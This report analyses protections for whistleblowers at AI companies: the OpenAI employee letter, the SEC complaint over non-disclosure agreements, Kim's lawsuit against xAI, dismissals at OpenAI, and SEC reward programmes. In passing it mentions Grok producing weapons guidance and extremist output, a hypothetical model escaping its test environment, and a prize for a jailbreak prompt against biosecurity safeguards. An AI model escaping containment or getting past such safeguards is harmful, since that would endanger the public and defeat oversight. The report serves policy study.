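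OpenAI's changes in May had gone some way towards the first principle. The fourth goes much further, because it would protect people who publish company secrets. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but wanted them to remain free to go public if there is none. They did not say who should decide whether a process is adequate or has failed. If a board hears an engineer's warning and rejects it, the board may think the process worked while the engineer thinks it failed.

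OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Hilton, who had signed the letter, welcomed the end of the non-disparagement clauses, but pointed out in InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that employees could still fear being fired and sued for damages.

Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping secrets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear that staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The letter's third principle protects trade secrets, but its fourth relies on people not releasing confidential information "unnecessarily". A company and its critics will disagree about what is necessary, because nearly any detail of how a laboratory trained a powerful model could be relevant to its risks.

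Some information is also dangerous in itself. An engineer who published a way around a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons would alert the public, but would also show criminals what to try. This is a good reason not to protect every public disclosure, but the information need not stay inside the company, since a regulator or expert body could investigate it in confidence. The letter's second principle is that companies should provide that kind of channel.

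Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The lack of detail made the accusation hard for readers to assess, and was probably due in part to the confidentiality the signatories were protesting against. OpenAI had released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it, but they still had to keep its secrets.

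### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 it emerged that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. The SEC bans contracts that impede people from reporting violations to it. The complaint offered a way around the problem described in the letter, because a contract that stopped employees from talking to the SEC would be illegal even if rushing a safety test was not.

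ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported on a letter to the SEC's chair, dated 1 July, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements penalised employees who raised concerns with regulators. According to Transformer, the agreements also appeared to require staff to get permission before raising such concerns. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, called the contracts illegal, but no court or agency had decided that they were.

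This accusation was more serious than Vox's, because a company can argue that it is entitled to buy a former employee's silence towards the press, but it has no such argument for blocking reports to the authorities. The Decoder reported OpenAI's response that its whistleblower policy respected employees' rights and that it had already changed its exit process. OpenAI has denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators.

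Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked its permission to give information to federal authorities. The last question matters because even one such request would suggest that an employee thought she needed permission, whatever OpenAI had intended.

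No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public. The agency often says nothing about investigations it closes without charges, so its silence does not mean it found the contracts lawful. Even a penalty would have had a limited effect on AI safety, because the agency's rule protects only reports to the SEC about securities violations and would not have helped somebody who told a newspaper that a model was dangerous.

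### Whistleblowing policies and current contracts

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to become the second. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would do the same.

Transformer found OpenAI's policy quite general, with little detail about how the company would protect people who used it. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company if a report led to a dispute. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel independent of senior executives and lawyers, preferably run by the board, with monthly updates for the person who made the report.

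Koch also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happened to them. OpenAI had not committed to this by December 2025. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether employees trust the channel enough to use it. A published policy still has some value, because employees can read it before deciding whom to tell, and watchdog groups can check whether the company follows it.

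Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish these policies. He said one AI company, which he did not name, had responded with a legal letter demanding that the campaign stop.

Some companies enforce contracts against former staff who speak out. Facebook's former director of public policy, Sarah Wynn-Williams, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, and Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. At a public event in London in November 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached Facebook.

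On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work and was "not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life". The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist there who had resigned earlier that month for similar reasons, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said he had objected to it through a formal disclosure in September and that nothing had changed. Other British staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause.

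IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that on 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. A few days later Google said it had recently limited the ban in new hires' contracts to their period of employment. It did not say whether it would amend existing contracts, so employees who signed them have only an internal assurance, which a later executive could withdraw more easily than a contract amendment.

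British law gives them some protection. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, and a report of a danger to health or safety can qualify even if nobody has broken a law. A warning about a hazardous model would therefore be more likely to be protected in Britain than in most American states. General criticism of Google's lawful military contracts, which Liguori and Kirsch wanted to speak about, probably would not qualify.

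### Group letters and public resignations

Insiders now often speak out together. In 2026, when Anthropic was resisting pressure from the Pentagon over how the department could use AI, nearly 50 OpenAI and 175 Google employees signed an open letter backing limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous killing. More than 100 Google AI employees separately wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Insiders also signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July.

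A company can dismiss one critic more easily than 175. The signatories of such a letter can also avoid breaching confidentiality, because they are giving an opinion on a public dispute. For the same reason, a letter rarely gives a court or an attorney general new evidence. The Larkfield engineer's memo would be far more useful to either than a letter in which a hundred people say the company should be more careful.

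Other insiders resign and explain why. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have resigned publicly in 2026 over the dangers of AI. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that such protests work partly because companies worry about losing the talented people they need. A well-known researcher therefore has more influence than a junior one. But a researcher who resigns can no longer see what the company does next, and her departure may leave fewer people inside who are willing to object.

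Sharing confidential evidence is still much riskier than sharing an opinion. In late 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it accused of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

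## Employees dismissed after raising safety concerns at xAI and OpenAI

OpenAI denies that it dismissed those three researchers for raising safety concerns. Employers nearly always deny this. They can lawfully dismiss people for almost any other reason, so a whistleblower has to show that her report was at least part of the real reason. Most of the evidence is on the company's computers or in her managers' memories.

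The most detailed public account of such a dismissal comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who sued Elon Musk's xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. Kim says xAI fired him for warning that its chatbot, Grok, was biased and could help people make weapons. His version of events inside the company comes from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. No court appears to have ruled on his claims.

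### What Kim alleges

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and says he lived in the office for his first four months. He built a platform that thousands of workers later used to collect training data and evaluate models. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of the company's founders.

Kim alleges that Ba called safety work useless, told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway", and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. Kim also says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions.

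In June 2025 Kim started a study of Grok's biases with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. He says he warned Ba that the model was biased. On 8 July Grok began praising Hitler on the social network X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express. Kim blames clumsy instructions xAI gave Grok to make it less "woke". He moved to the safety team full time that month.

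On Friday 12 September Kim updated Musk on the project. He says Musk told him that Ba had been unable to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. Kim and Hendrycks were planning a demonstration for the following week. On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, said the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there were no grounds for dismissal. Kim messaged Musk that night to ask for his job back but got no reply.

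xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). As of early December, neither company appears to have made its defence public, and Kim's complaint seems to be the latest public step in the case.

### Which warnings California law protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. She can report it to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or another employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The section also forbids punishing her because the employer thinks she may report something later, which could cover Kim's planned demonstration.

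The section protects an employee even if making such reports is part of her job. Without that rule, safety researchers would have little protection, because companies pay them to find and report problems. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), California's highest court held that a report counts even if the recipient already knew about the problem. xAI therefore cannot defeat the claim just by showing that Ba had already heard the concerns.

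The table lists Kim's main alleged warnings. The last column matters because a California law in force since 2024 presumes retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of their protected report. For Kim, that period began on 17 June 2025.

| Date | Alleged warning | Recipient | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI gave safety too few resources and too little support | Hendrycks and Ba | No |
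| January 2025 | Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba | No |
| About June or July 2025 | Grok was biased | Ba | Probably |
| July 2025 | Grok needed stricter biological-risk tests and training to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team | Yes |
| August 2025 | A written report on discrimination by the model | The legal department, with a copy to Ba | Yes |
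| 12 September 2025 | An update on the bias project | Musk | Yes |

Kim says he gave most of these warnings to Ba, his supervisor, so that part of his claim looks sound. Telling Hendrycks might not have been enough, because he was an adviser and may have had no power to correct anything.

It is harder to say whether Kim was reporting illegal conduct. Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* (2026), a law firm's page about the case, suggests that reporting a threat to public safety is enough, but the wording of section 1102.5 is narrower. Employees do not have to name a statute when they complain, but California courts distinguish reports of lawbreaking from disagreements about policy, and "we should spend more on safety" sounds like a policy disagreement.

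Kim's lawyers therefore list laws that he believed xAI was breaking. One is a federal ban on teaching someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use the information for a violent crime. A chatbot that explains anthrax to anyone who asks is dangerous, but its developer usually does not know what a particular user intends. The lawyers also cite consumer-protection law, arguing that xAI misrepresented Grok as safe and unbiased. That argument is more plausible, though the warnings they describe were mostly about the model, not how xAI advertised it.

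Kim does not have to prove that xAI broke any of these laws, only that he had reasonable cause to think so. xAI can argue that he simply wanted a safer product and that his lawyers found the statutes afterwards. His best answer is the August report, because people do not usually send a document to the legal department unless they think there is a legal problem. xAI might try to keep the report out of court as a confidential communication with its lawyers, but that would not stop Kim from testifying about what he found.

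The complaint's clearest accusation of lawbreaking may not help Kim. He says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests required by European Union law, until Musk intervened. But Kim does not say that he reported this, and section 1102.5 covers only American law.

SB 53 cannot fill these gaps, because Newsom signed it two weeks after Ba fired Kim, and its protections for AI whistleblowers took effect the following January.

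### How a jury would decide the motive

Under section 1102.6, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

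The second standard is much higher than the first. If jurors think there is a 55% chance that Kim's warnings contributed to his dismissal, and a 60% chance that xAI would have fired him even without them, Kim wins, because 55% is enough to meet the first standard and 60% is well short of the high probability that xAI would have to show.

Many courts used to apply a test from discrimination law, in which the employer only had to offer a lawful reason and the employee then had to prove that it was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (2022), Kruger explained for California's highest court why section 1102.6 governs instead. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to unwanted colours so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. Lawson reported this, and PPG later fired him, citing poor sales. A trial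 judge applied the old test and ended his case before a jury heard it. Morrison Foerster's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Standards for Whistleblower Claims Under California Labor Code*, a law firm's note for employers, warns that it is now harder for them to win before trial.

That helps Kim a great deal, because he does not have to prove that Ba's stated reason was false. Even if the project was going badly, Ba may still have fired him partly because of the warnings.

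Timing is Kim's best evidence that his reports were a contributing factor in his dismissal. Ba fired him three days after he briefed Musk and just before a planned demonstration. Ba's alleged remarks about safety would also help, as would the copy of the August report, which shows that Ba knew what Kim had found. The 90-day presumption comes from section 98.6 of the Labor Code, under which Kim also sues. His complaint does not mention the presumption, but he can still rely on it if the judge agrees that his recent reports were protected. xAI could rebut it with evidence that it had another reason for firing him.

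Kim also says Ba kept changing his explanation. This would be damaging if true, since a manager with a genuine reason can usually stick to it. But Kim does not describe most of the explanations, and he heard about some of them only from Hendrycks. Hendrycks would need to testify, and xAI's lawyers would point out that he runs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that made Kim its president days before the lawsuit. Ba would be an even more important witness, but he left xAI for the University of Toronto in February 2026, and a California court cannot simply order someone in Canada to appear.

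xAI can use the timing as well. By Kim's own account, he had been complaining since December 2024, and the company let him move to the safety team in July 2025. If his complaints were intolerable, Ba waited a long time to act on them. What changed in September, on Kim's telling, is that Musk had begun to doubt Ba's competence. Ba may have wanted to get rid of a subordinate who was making him look bad in front of Musk. That would be an ugly motive but not clearly an illegal one, unless the content of Kim's reports was also part of it. With a "contributing factor" test, jurors do not have to separate the two motives completely.

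At the second step, xAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed Kim even without the warnings. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction, requires proof that the employer would have dismissed the employee "anyway at that time". A poor review from August would therefore help xAI, but a list of faults compiled in October would not. xAI might also point to a reorganisation, since Business Insider reported that the company had laid off about 500 data annotators on the day Kim briefed Musk, and Kim had built the platform such workers used. But by then he was working full time on safety, and Ba allegedly gave the safety project as the reason for his dismissal.

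Kim would not win his case just by showing that he was right about Grok. His lawyers emphasize the MechaHitler episode and the sexual deepfakes that Grok produced after he left. The MechaHitler episode makes his concern about bias look reasonable, but the deepfakes have little to do with the warnings he describes in detail, and neither shows why Ba fired him.

### Kim's other claims

Kim also sues for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, the court-made exception that Todd Jarrell relied on unsuccessfully in West Virginia. California judges have been more generous to employees. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector of aircraft parts said his employer had dismissed him for objecting to shipments of parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal aviation rules reflected a public policy of keeping passengers safe.

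No comparable set of safety rules for chatbots existed when Kim lost his job. He relies on section 1102.5 itself and on a state declaration that AI should not discriminate and needs "proactive guardrails" against dangers such as bioterrorism. The declaration comes from a 2024 act mainly about state agencies' use of AI, so xAI can argue that it states goals and imposes no duty on a private developer. The test of motive is also stricter here, because Kim would have to show that his reports were a substantial reason for the dismissal, not just a contributing factor.

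His last two claims are weaker. He asks for punitive damages under the Unfair Competition Law, which does not provide for damages. He also says that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting, in breach of an implied promise to deal fairly. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court refused to let that promise override employment at will. It left room for claims by employees whose company cheated them out of pay they had already earned, but unvested equity is not fully earned.

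### Three disputes at OpenAI

Ryan Beiermeister led the OpenAI team that writes rules for how people may use its products. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*. She had told colleagues she opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. She reportedly also doubted OpenAI could keep this material away from teenagers, and thought its measures against child exploitation content were not effective enough.

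OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She calls the accusation "absolutely false". The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation. That is true of outsiders, but a court could find out when the colleague complained, whether the people who decided to fire her knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against other executives. Press reports do not settle any of this. According to those reports, several other employees also had concerns about adult mode. If they kept their jobs, that slightly favours OpenAI, though few of them can have been as senior as she was.

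Even if Beiermeister could prove motive, she might struggle to win a claim under section 1102.5. Offering erotica to adults is generally legal, so her main objection looks like a disagreement about policy. Her concerns about children are closer to a report of lawbreaking, but she would have to show that she suspected an actual violation and told someone with the authority to deal with it.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling superhuman AI, in April 2024. Press reports said that OpenAI had accused him of leaking. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said that after a security incident he had sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and that OpenAI had given him a formal warning for it. He said OpenAI later told him that the memo was a major reason for firing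 him rather than warning him again. He said the alleged leak was a planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he considered sensitive. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account of that conversation is accurate, it is much stronger evidence than timing, because the company would have admitted the connection. But only he has described the conversation in public. He also acknowledges sending the document to outsiders, which gives OpenAI a reason for dismissing him that does not depend on the memo.

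OpenAI's dismissals of three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026 were similar. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out.

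Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an AI-testing nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. The researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

When an employee is dismissed over a disclosure, it is very hard to tell whether the employer is punishing misconduct or retaliating for a warning. OpenAI can punish a genuine breach of confidentiality, even by someone whose warnings it dislikes. Korbak's dismissal would look much worse if other employees had shared similar material with METR and kept their jobs. METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI, so section 1102.5 probably would not protect a warning he gave only to METR, even though OpenAI had invited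 METR to investigate.

### What outsiders can infer

Safety researchers raise concerns routinely, so almost any dismissal will come soon after a warning, and the timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation. The employer's stated reason is also weak evidence, because the employer chooses it and can often find a rule the employee has broken if it looks hard enough.

A former employee's silence about being fired is also poor evidence that no retaliation occurred. On 3 October 2025, less than three weeks after Ba fired him, Kim posted a cheerful message on X that began "September was my last month at xAI!" The part quoted in LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* describes his work and doesn't mention the dismissal. Anyone counting retaliation cases from public statements that autumn would probably have missed his. xAI's lawyers may quote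 the post to suggest that he left on good terms, but people looking for work have reasons to be polite about a former employer.

A dismissal may make colleagues more cautious, whatever the real motive was. The three OpenAI researchers said they feared the company's statements about their dismissals had already made others less willing to disagree openly. Kim says most of xAI's safety team left after he did, but he does not establish that they left because of his dismissal.

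### Arbitration, cost and visas

Many disputes like these never reach a public court because the employee agreed in advance to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. Alexander Colvin, a labour-relations scholar at Cornell, estimated in 2018 that such agreements covered more than half of non-union private-sector workers in the United States. It is unclear whether Kim signed one. If he did, xAI could ask the judge to send the case to arbitration, despite his demand for a jury.

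Employees in California can still win in arbitration. The employer has to pay the arbitrator, who can award the same remedies as a court. But the hearing is usually private, and the employee typically gets less evidence from the company and has almost no right to appeal. The public loses more than the employee does. If Kim had gone straight to arbitration, outsiders might never have heard about Ba's alleged remarks, and no ruling would guide the next AI engineer with a similar claim. Sayidali and colleagues note that pending federal bills would keep AI whistleblowers' retaliation claims out of forced arbitration.

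Legal fees probably deter AI researchers less than they deter most people. Lawyers often take employment cases for a share of the winnings, and lost equity can make those winnings large. California courts can also order an employer to pay a successful whistleblower's legal fees under section 1102.5. The time a case takes is a bigger deterrent. Lawson sued in 2018, and it took until 2022 just to settle which test applied to his case. Meanwhile, a claimant may have to find work in an industry with only a handful of frontier developers, any of which might hesitate to hire someone who is suing a rival. She also loses access to her evidence immediately, as Kim did when xAI took his laptop. If she copies files before leaving, the company may sue her for taking them.

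Foreign employees can have much less time. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. She can continue a lawsuit from abroad, but by then she may have given up her home and career in the United States.

California bans employers from using immigration threats to punish workwho assert their rights. In the *Kolla's* case, a nightclub employee complained about unpaid wages, and the owner fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. An AI company would not need to make such a threat to an employee on an H-1B visa, because she already knows she could lose her immigration status if she loses her job.

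## The US financial whistleblower programme as a model

An employee who wins a retaliation case mostly gets back what she lost. In finance, the US government also pays people for useful reports, through a whistleblower programme that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the programme, and proposals to protect AI whistleblowers borrow more from it than from any other.

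### From tip to award

Anyone can send the SEC a tip, including an outsider who has detected a fraud from public documents. Whistleblowers must come forward voluntarily, before investigators ask them about the subject, and their tips must contain original information from their own knowledge or analysis. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for them.

A whistleblower whose information leads to an enforcement action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions can apply for an award of 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects. If the SEC collects $40 million, the award would be between $4 million and $12 million. The money comes from a fund financed by penalties on wrongdoers, but she gets nothing if the wrongdoers in her case never pay. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and saved investigators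 a lot of time, yet received no payment because the agency had not collected any money.

If the largest possible award is about $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30%. For bigger awards, it considers how important the information was, how much the whistleblower helped, and whether she used her company's internal reporting system. In fiscal year 2025, it reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in or profited from the misconduct.

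The SEC does not name the whistleblowers it pays or link their awards to particular cases. But it cannot promise complete secrecy, because a court may order it to hand over documents that identify a whistleblower.

In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* gives similar totals for earlier years.

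| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | People paid | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 68 | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | $158 million | 65 | 348 |

Nearly half of the 2023 total came from a single award of $279 million, the SEC's largest according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). Most people who claim an award get nothing. In 2025 the SEC issued final denials to 275 people, and it denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards often come years after the tip, so the recent fall in enforcement actions may mean fewer awards later.

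### Rule 21F-17 and non-disclosure agreements

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule and face civil penalties just by imposing such an agreement, even if it never silenced anybody. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts relied on this rule.

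In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million for breaking the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers. The firm had asked customers who received credits or settlements of more than $1,000 to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own initiative, and hundreds signed. The SEC did not have to show that the agreements had stopped any customer from reporting.

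The Government Accountability Office's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), which Sayidali and colleagues cite, calls this the highest penalty the SEC has imposed for impeding a report. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over impeding reports since the programme began, but only five over retaliation. One likely reason is that a contract's wording can be enough to prove that a company impeded reports, whereas to prove retaliation, Kim's lawyers have to show what Jimmy Ba was thinking.

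The GAO found that even unenforceable non-disclosure agreements deter people from reporting. It based this finding on the informed opinions of specialists it interviewed at six organisations, and did not measure how many reports were lost.

Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told the GAO that some people had refused to talk to them because of non-disclosure agreements, and that others had talked only after notifying the company, which gave it time to prepare its answers. The FTC also has no power to protect informants from retaliation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, but it cannot take complaints about retaliation for reporting to the FTC.

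### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The best-known study of the subject is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Dyck and his colleagues' figure is much lower than the 40% that Ganz and Koch cite for whistleblowers. The 40% appears to come from a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which counted tips from anyone, including customers and suppliers. Only about half of the tips came from employees, so employees exposed roughly 20% of the frauds, which is close to what Dyck and his colleagues found.

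Dyck and his colleagues also found signs that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, and the False Claims Act lets people who sue over fraud against the government keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

Health care differs from other industries in many ways besides the rewards, which weakens the comparison. The comparison also covers only frauds that somebody exposed. If rewards only led nurses to report frauds that a journalist would have found a year later, the share of frauds exposed by employees would rise without any more frauds coming to light.

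The same three economists later tried to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, and their books came under suspicion. The economists compared how much fraud emerged at those companies and at others, and estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If they were more likely to, the true detection rate is higher.

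### Whether rewards and internal reports help

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, measured the effect of the money more directly, using appeals court rulings that changed whistleblowers' chances of a reward under the False Claims Act in some parts of the country. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share were settled. If the money had mainly attracted weak cases, those shares should have fallen.

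This is good evidence that rewards bring out information the government can use. It applies less well to the SEC because sending the SEC a tip is free, while a False Claims Act whistleblower has to file a lawsuit, normally with a lawyer who expects to be paid only if it succeeds.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied whether the SEC's programme deters fraud. They compared companies first exposed to whistleblower rewards in 2010 with companies already exposed under state laws, and estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. This estimate is more relevant to deterrence than a count of tips, but it depends on how well the researchers could infer fraud that nobody had reported.

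In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports that employees of American public companies had made through systems run by one provider, NAVEX Global. Companies with report numbers one standard deviation above average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

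So heavy use of a hotline is not a sign that a company is unusually dishonest. The study cannot show that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less. Companies that hide their problems better could also face fewer lawsuits, but it is hard to see why they would receive more reports.

### How often employers retaliate

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often whistleblowers face retaliation. Dyck and his colleagues found that in 82% of cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their duties changed significantly. But these employees had exposed major frauds, and the figure excludes anyone who stayed anonymous.

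The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit, surveys ordinary employees instead. In its 2020 survey, 79% of American workers who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Employers can hardly have become so much worse in three years, so the result probably depends a lot on the survey's design and timing.

Official records have the opposite problem, because they include only people who file a formal complaint. GAO counts 4,773 retaliation complaints to OSHA that were resolved in the employee's favour between 2018 and 2023. Only 203 of these, about 4%, ended with OSHA finding reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated. The rest were settlements, which employers may have agreed to because they were guilty or just to avoid legal fees. An AI researcher deciding whether to speak out therefore cannot look up how likely retaliation is,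 though the data show that it is common enough to fear and that officials seldom establish it.

### Where AI differs from finance

SEC awards depend on a fine, so a programme modelled on them would pay nothing to someone who reports dangerous but legal conduct. Where AI law does provide for fines, they may be too small. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, so the fine for a single violation would not exceed the SEC's threshold for an award. If California paid awards at the SEC's rates without that threshold, a whistleblower would get $100,000 to $300,000 from a maximum fine, about what the median Anthropic engineer earns in equity in a year.

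An insider at an AI company, public or private, can use the SEC's existing programme if the company has misled investors, for example by telling them it ran safety tests that it had skipped. In 2018 the SEC accused Theranos, a private blood-testing company, of raising more than $700 million by fraud. But its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled for a $500,000 penalty, which alone was too small to trigger a whistleblower award. Two employees who had doubted the blood tests took their concerns to laboratory regulators, who could act on a danger to patients. Frontier AI has no equivalent regulator with the power to shut down an unsafe laboratory.

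Employees of private companies also have less protection when they report internally. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee of a listed company who has told only her manager about a fraud can rely on the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but that law generally doesn't cover private companies. If OpenAI completes its planned listing, its staff will gain Sarbanes-Oxley protection, but only for concerns such as fraud against shareholders.

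AI safety warnings also differ from reports of securities fraud because they are often predictions. A fraud has usually begun by the time someone reports it, so investigators can check the tip against bank records and emails. If an engineer warns that a model may escape from its test environment and the company then fixes the environment, nobody can be sure that the model would otherwise have escaped. The engineer may have prevented a great deal of harm, but there is no financial penalty from which to pay her a reward.

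A government could pay for the information itself. Britain's competition authority offers up to £250,000 for tips about cartels and decides the amount case by case rather than as a percentage of the fine. AI companies already pay for some warnings in a similar way. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that could get past its safeguards on ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. The task suited a prize because success was easy to define. It would be much harder to define a test for a claim that management is rushing a release.

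AI tips can also be dangerous to handle. If a tip about false accounts leaks, the harm falls mainly on the whistleblower and the company. A tip about a model's biological capabilities might contain the prompts that produce dangerous answers, and an anonymous whistleblower would also have to show them to a lawyer. An agency could ask for a short description first and take the technical details later, in a secure setting. The agency would need staff who can tell which details are hazardous, and Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving AI reports have technical expertise or ready access to it.

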